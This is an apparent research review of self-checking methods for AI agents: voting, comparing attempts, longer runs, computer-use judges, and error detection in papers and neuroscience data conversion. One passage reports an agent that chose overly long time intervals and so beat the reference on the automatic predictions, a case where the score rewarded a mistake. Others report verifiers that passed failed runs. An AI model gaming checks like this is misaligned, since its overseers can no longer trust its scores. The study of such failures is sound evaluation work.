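Four attempts raised pass@k by roughly half on average. Comparing attempts in pairs recovered almost two thirds of the possible gain on coding and none of it on tool use. One likely reason is that the record of a coding attempt often includes test results and error messages. In customer service, which makes up about half of the tool-use tasks, the record may show nothing wrong when the agent has skipped a step, as in the tau2-bench experiments with outside scorers.

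Voting recovered 57% of the possible gain on search and 58% on reasoning. Both tasks have short final answers that a model can match even when the wording differs. On reasoning, voting did much better than comparing attempts in pairs, perhaps because one bad comparison can eliminate the only correct attempt, while a vote uses all four answers.

The paper also gives voting results for coding and tool use, but no agent could obtain them without access to the grading. For coding, the researchers ran the hidden tests on every attempt and counted a task as solved if most attempts passed. They applied the same majority rule to the graded outcomes of the customer-service tasks, and averaged the graded scores for the remaining tool-use tasks.

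### Do models judge their own work better than GPT-5 does?

Li and colleagues also had each model judge its own attempts one at a time as correct or wrong, and had GPT-5 judge the same attempts. With four attempts, self-judgment scored higher on average than GPT-5's judgment in every domain, for example 21.3% against 12.0% on search and 58.5% against 41.5% on tool use. The researchers suggest that models are better at evaluating work that resembles their own reasoning.

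The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it averages the verdicts only over attempts that were correct. It therefore lowers a judge's score for rejecting good work but not for accepting bad work. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts are correct. A judge that approves all 100 gets full credit, although it doesn't separate correct attempts from wrong ones. A judge that approves 30 of the correct attempts and rejects all 60 wrong ones is far more useful but scores lower.

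GPT-5 may therefore have been a worse judge or only a stricter one. Greater strictness fits the BOBA-Bench reviews, in which strict reviewers accepted more of their own work than of other models' work, whether the work was faulty or correct. To decide between the two explanations, the researchers would have to report how often each judge approved wrong attempts.

With a single attempt per task, GPT-5 approved about 86% of the correct work in coding and 84% in reasoning, but only 44% in tool use and 34% in search. A judge of a search result can see which pages the agent visited, but it often can't tell whether a better answer exists on a page the agent never opened.

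### Working longer on the same attempt

An agent could also spend the extra computation on one longer attempt. Li and colleagues tested this by instructing agents to keep working whenever they tried to finish, until their context (the accumulated record of the task) reached a set length.

The average success rate on coding rose from 13.9% with 64,000 tokens of context to 19.5% with 96,000, then fell to 15.3% with 128,000. Search improved from 14.3% to 20.0% at 112,000 tokens, then fell slightly to 19.3%. On tool use, the longest runs did worst, with 36.5% at 128,000 tokens compared with 45.3% at 64,000.

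To locate the point where longer runs stop helping, the researchers compare each context length with the next one on the same tasks. They calculate a cautious estimate of the gain:

lower bound = average gain − 1.645 × standard error

The plateau is the last length at which this bound is above zero. For Qwen3-235B on search, it was 112,000 tokens. This model ran each task once at each length, starting from scratch each time, so some changes from right to wrong were due to chance. But agents also abandoned correct answers as the record grew.

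Neither summarizing the record at each step nor feedback from GPT-5 removed the plateau, although the feedback raised the scores. In SWE-Master, a higher limit on interactions helped a coding agent. The results differ because that agent could stop when it considered the work finished. Forcing an agent to continue after that point gives it more chances to undo good work, and having code to run didn't prevent this.

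### Voting on free text

Voting works on search questions because their answers are short. Longer text rarely repeats word for word, so voting on it requires another way to recognize agreement. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) put all the responses into one prompt and asked the model to select the most consistent one. For example, if each response lists several names and no two lists match, the model can pick the list whose names appear most often in the others.

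With eight responses from PaLM 2-L, a Google model of the time, this method scored 90.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 90.4% for an ordinary vote. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers repeat common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% for a random pick to 67.7%.

The results on summaries are harder to interpret. On government reports, summaries selected for being the most consistent scored 40.2 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a summary written by a person, compared with 38.5 for a random pick. Asking for the most detailed summary instead raised the score to 42.4. Because this gain is larger, the score is weak evidence that agreement identifies better summaries. Longer summaries may score higher because they contain more of the words in the human-written one.

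The method also depends on the model's ability to compare many texts at once. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal, 2026) tested it again with two newer 8-billion-parameter models. On news summaries, it did slightly worse than picking at random. On HumanEval, it raised Llama's score from 66.0% to 70.0% when choosing among eight programs, but only to 67.5% when choosing among 128.

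Their own method votes without asking a model to compare the texts. It converts each response into an embedding, groups responses whose embeddings are close together, and returns the one nearest the middle of the largest group. With 256 responses per task, the results were:

| | Random pick | Embedding vote | Exact vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 8B | 52.8% | 63.9% | 71.9% |
| HumanEval, Llama 8B | 66.0% | 70.1% | |
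| HumanEval, Qwen 8B | 83.5% | 88.1% | |
| News summaries, Llama 8B (ROUGE-1) | 29.2 | 30.0 | |
| News summaries, Qwen 8B (ROUGE-1) | 27.8 | 28.2 | |

On mathematics, the embedding vote recovered a little over half of the gain from an exact vote. It reached 69.2% when the method compared only the final answers. Two solutions can arrive at the same number through different reasoning, and their embeddings reflect the reasoning as well as the number. This is a reason to reduce each response to the part that matters before voting, whenever the task allows it.

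Embeddings seem most useful for avoiding unusual responses. Picking the response whose embedding was farthest from the average lowered Llama's score on MATH-500 to 30.0%, well below the score from picking at random. An operator could use embeddings to discard outliers, though this would also discard correct answers that few samples reach.

Voting raised summary scores by at most about one ROUGE point, and Qwen 32B gained nothing. Because ROUGE measures word overlap, we can't tell from the scores whether voting selected poor summaries or good ones with different wording. Human readers would have to compare the summaries, and Ontalvilla and colleagues did not run that comparison.

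A simple word comparison can replace embeddings on some tasks. Ro and colleagues tested how well ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap of words in the same order, identifies answers with the same meaning. Its AUROC was 0.83 for instruction-following and 0.88 for tool use, but 0.56 for code and 0.35 for mathematics. Two mathematical solutions can share nearly every word but differ in the final number, so the best way to detect agreement depends on which differences matter in the task.

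Even exact matching doesn't help when models share an error, as they often did on the Colombian law questions.

### Using a computer

Tasks on an ordinary desktop are closer to programming, because the agent can act and look at the result. But the evidence is a long series of screenshots, most of which have little to do with whether the task succeeded.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, turn this record into a short account of what changed. For every action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after. If the agent clicked on something, the system marks the spot and enlarges the area around it so the model can check whether the click worked. A judge then reads the accounts of all the attempts together, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks the best attempt.

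They tested this on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a Linux desktop. A single attempt with GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time, and the judge's pick from ten attempts succeeded 69.9% of the time. The judge picked a failed attempt on about 34 of the tasks where another attempt had succeeded. Oracle selection would therefore have reached about 79.4%, and the recovered share was:

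(69.9 − 62.6) / (79.4 − 62.6) = 43%

This is slightly above the range for complete coding systems that choose without access to the right answers. The method also raised scores on Windows from 50.2% to 56.6% and on Android phones from 68.1% to 71.6%, with three attempts each.

Comparing attempts side by side worked much better than rating them separately. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time. Rating ten attempts separately and choosing the highest-rated one gave 50.4%, while comparing them gave 60.2%. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports a similar difference for single actions, with a success rate of 64.3% when a judge compared possible next actions and 58.0% when it rated each one alone. The advantage of comparison on coding tasks seems to carry over to computer use.

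The accounts of what changed mattered too. When the GPT-5 Mini judge saw only screenshots, its picks succeeded 56.0% of the time, and giving it a short summary of each attempt worked no better. Some errors remained even with the accounts. In one case, the model overlooked a minus sign in front of a number. In others, an agent finished the job with a short program and then overwrote the result by clicking around, and the judge preferred these attempts because the clicking produced a longer account.

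On the 159 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, the judge picked a success 78.4% of the time according to the benchmark's scripts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the apparent mistakes by hand and raised the figure to 92.8%, because the scripts accept only one predefined solution. They rechecked only the apparent mistakes, so the review could only raise the figure. The true accuracy is probably between the two.

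Adding different models raised pass@4, the share of tasks that at least one of four attempts solved, more reliably than it raised the success rate of the attempts the judge picked. With four attempts from a mix of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, pass@4 was 79.1% and the judge's picks succeeded 71.6% of the time. With one attempt from each of four models, pass@4 rose to 80.5%, but the success rate of the judge's picks fell to 68.4%.

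These methods require several attempts from the same starting point. A developer can copy a virtual computer ten times, but ten agents that share one email account or shopping cart can interfere with one another, and an email sent during a rejected attempt can't be undone. An agent without a safe copy to practise on can still check its single attempt, but such checks can be very lenient. According to *The Universal Verifier for Agent Benchmarks*, one earlier judge of computer-use runs passed more than 45% of failed runs, and another passed more than 22%. Microsoft's new verifier reduced this rate to near zero, partly by checking separate criteria and looking at every screenshot.

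### Finding errors in research papers

Research papers contain many claims that are either right or wrong, such as which data the researchers used or whether a result is statistically significant, so they are a good test of whether a model can find mistakes by reading. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott study papers that estimate the effects of public policies in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026). They needed an automatic check because their project had generated 1,000 such papers with AI, too many to review by hand.

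Their benchmark, CRED, is based on a catalogue of errors that such papers can contain. It measures recall, the share of known errors that a model finds. The first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July 2026 Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on papers with one planted error each. Over the past year, the lowest price for finding half of the errors fell roughly 90-fold.

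Recall does not measure false alarms, which can outnumber the correct warnings when most papers are sound. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision, the share of warnings that are right, only on an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no matching precision figure for the 99% recall.

Models also found a smaller share of the errors when a paper contained several, as a carelessly written paper might. Their stated confidence was too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a person could skip. The result is a large improvement in finding known types of error, but an operator can't yet accept a paper unread.

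### When several choices are defensible

Mistakes are harder to find when the task doesn't fully determine the right answer. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), each coding agent received the paper, code and data from one of eight studies of brain activity in mice and had to convert the data into a common format. A program then used the converted data to predict the animals' behaviour from their brain activity.

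Claude Code and Codex each converted every dataset three times. All 48 runs produced data in the right format that the program could use, but only 11 passed every automatic check of the result, including checks of the number of trials and neurons and the accuracy of the predictions.

Running the program could even reward a mistake. One agent divided time into intervals so long that they removed much of the variation in brain activity. This made the data easier to predict, and the agent scored higher than the researchers' reference solution. In other runs, Codex failed a check because it measured time in seconds while the reference used minutes, although the instructions specified neither unit and the choice didn't affect the predictions.

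Two people therefore rated 1,236 separate decisions in the agents' work, such as which trials to include. Agents then rated the same decisions, with or without the reference solution. Taking the first person's ratings as correct, the others did as follows:

| Judge | Mistakes found (recall) | Warnings that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Second person | 60% | 62% |
| Claude, with the reference solution | 72% | 34% |
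| Codex, with the reference solution | 86% | 29% |
| Claude, without it | 28% | 34% |
| Codex, without it | 56% | 28% |

With the reference solution, the judges found most of the mistakes but raised many false alarms, often because a solution differed from the reference in some unimportant way. Without the reference, which an agent on its own wouldn't have, they missed far more mistakes and their warnings were no more reliable. About 13% of the decisions were mistakes, so these warnings were right more often than random ones would have been, but most were still wrong. Having one developer's model judge the other's work didn't help.

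The two people agreed on 90% of all decisions, but the second found only 60% of what the first considered mistakes. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the task itself, and a perfect score may not mean much when experts disagree. CRED avoids this problem because its researchers know which errors the papers contain. That, along with differences between the models, probably explains part of the gap between CRED's 99% recall and the 28% to 56% here.

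Repeating the work might reveal some of the mistakes. For over 20% of the subtasks, the quality of an agent's three solutions differed by at least one grade on a five-grade scale, and for about 5% it differed by three. An agent could compare its runs and ask a scientist about the decisions that differ. Zhang and Branson didn't test this method. It would miss any mistake that all the runs share, and it would flag harmless differences, since several choices can be valid.

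Newer models and better instructions helped. With instructions revised after the first experiments, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91% from the judges with the reference solution. It still made mistakes in some conversions, and a single wrong decision can make a dataset unusable.

### What a task needs for self-checking to work

These experiments differ in their models, judges and scoring as well as their tasks, so they can't show exactly how much each feature of code contributes. A better test would change one feature and keep everything else the same. Menet and colleagues came close to this when they added a description of the hidden tests to quantum programming tasks, which more than doubled the gain from revision.

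The evidence so far suggests a different requirement for each method:

| Method | What the task needs | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Running the result | A visible sign of failure that depends on the purpose of the task | The mouse data, where a mistake improved the predictions |
| Voting | A way to recognize equivalent answers, and errors that don't repeat | Summaries, and the legal questions with popular wrong answers |
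| Comparing attempts | Records that show the relevant differences, and attempts that are safe to repeat | Tool use in General AgentBench |
| Reviewing one result | A clear standard for what counts as a mistake | The mouse data, without a reference solution |

Different parts of one job can suit different checks. Suppose an agent prepares an expense claim from a folder of receipts. It can calculate the total with a program. It can read a blurred receipt several times and check whether the amounts match exactly, though a smudge that makes a 1 look like a 7 may cause the same error every time. Whether a dinner counts as a business expense depends on the company's rules. If the agent doesn't have them, five attempts that all approve the dinner only repeat the same guess, so the agent should ask before submitting the claim.
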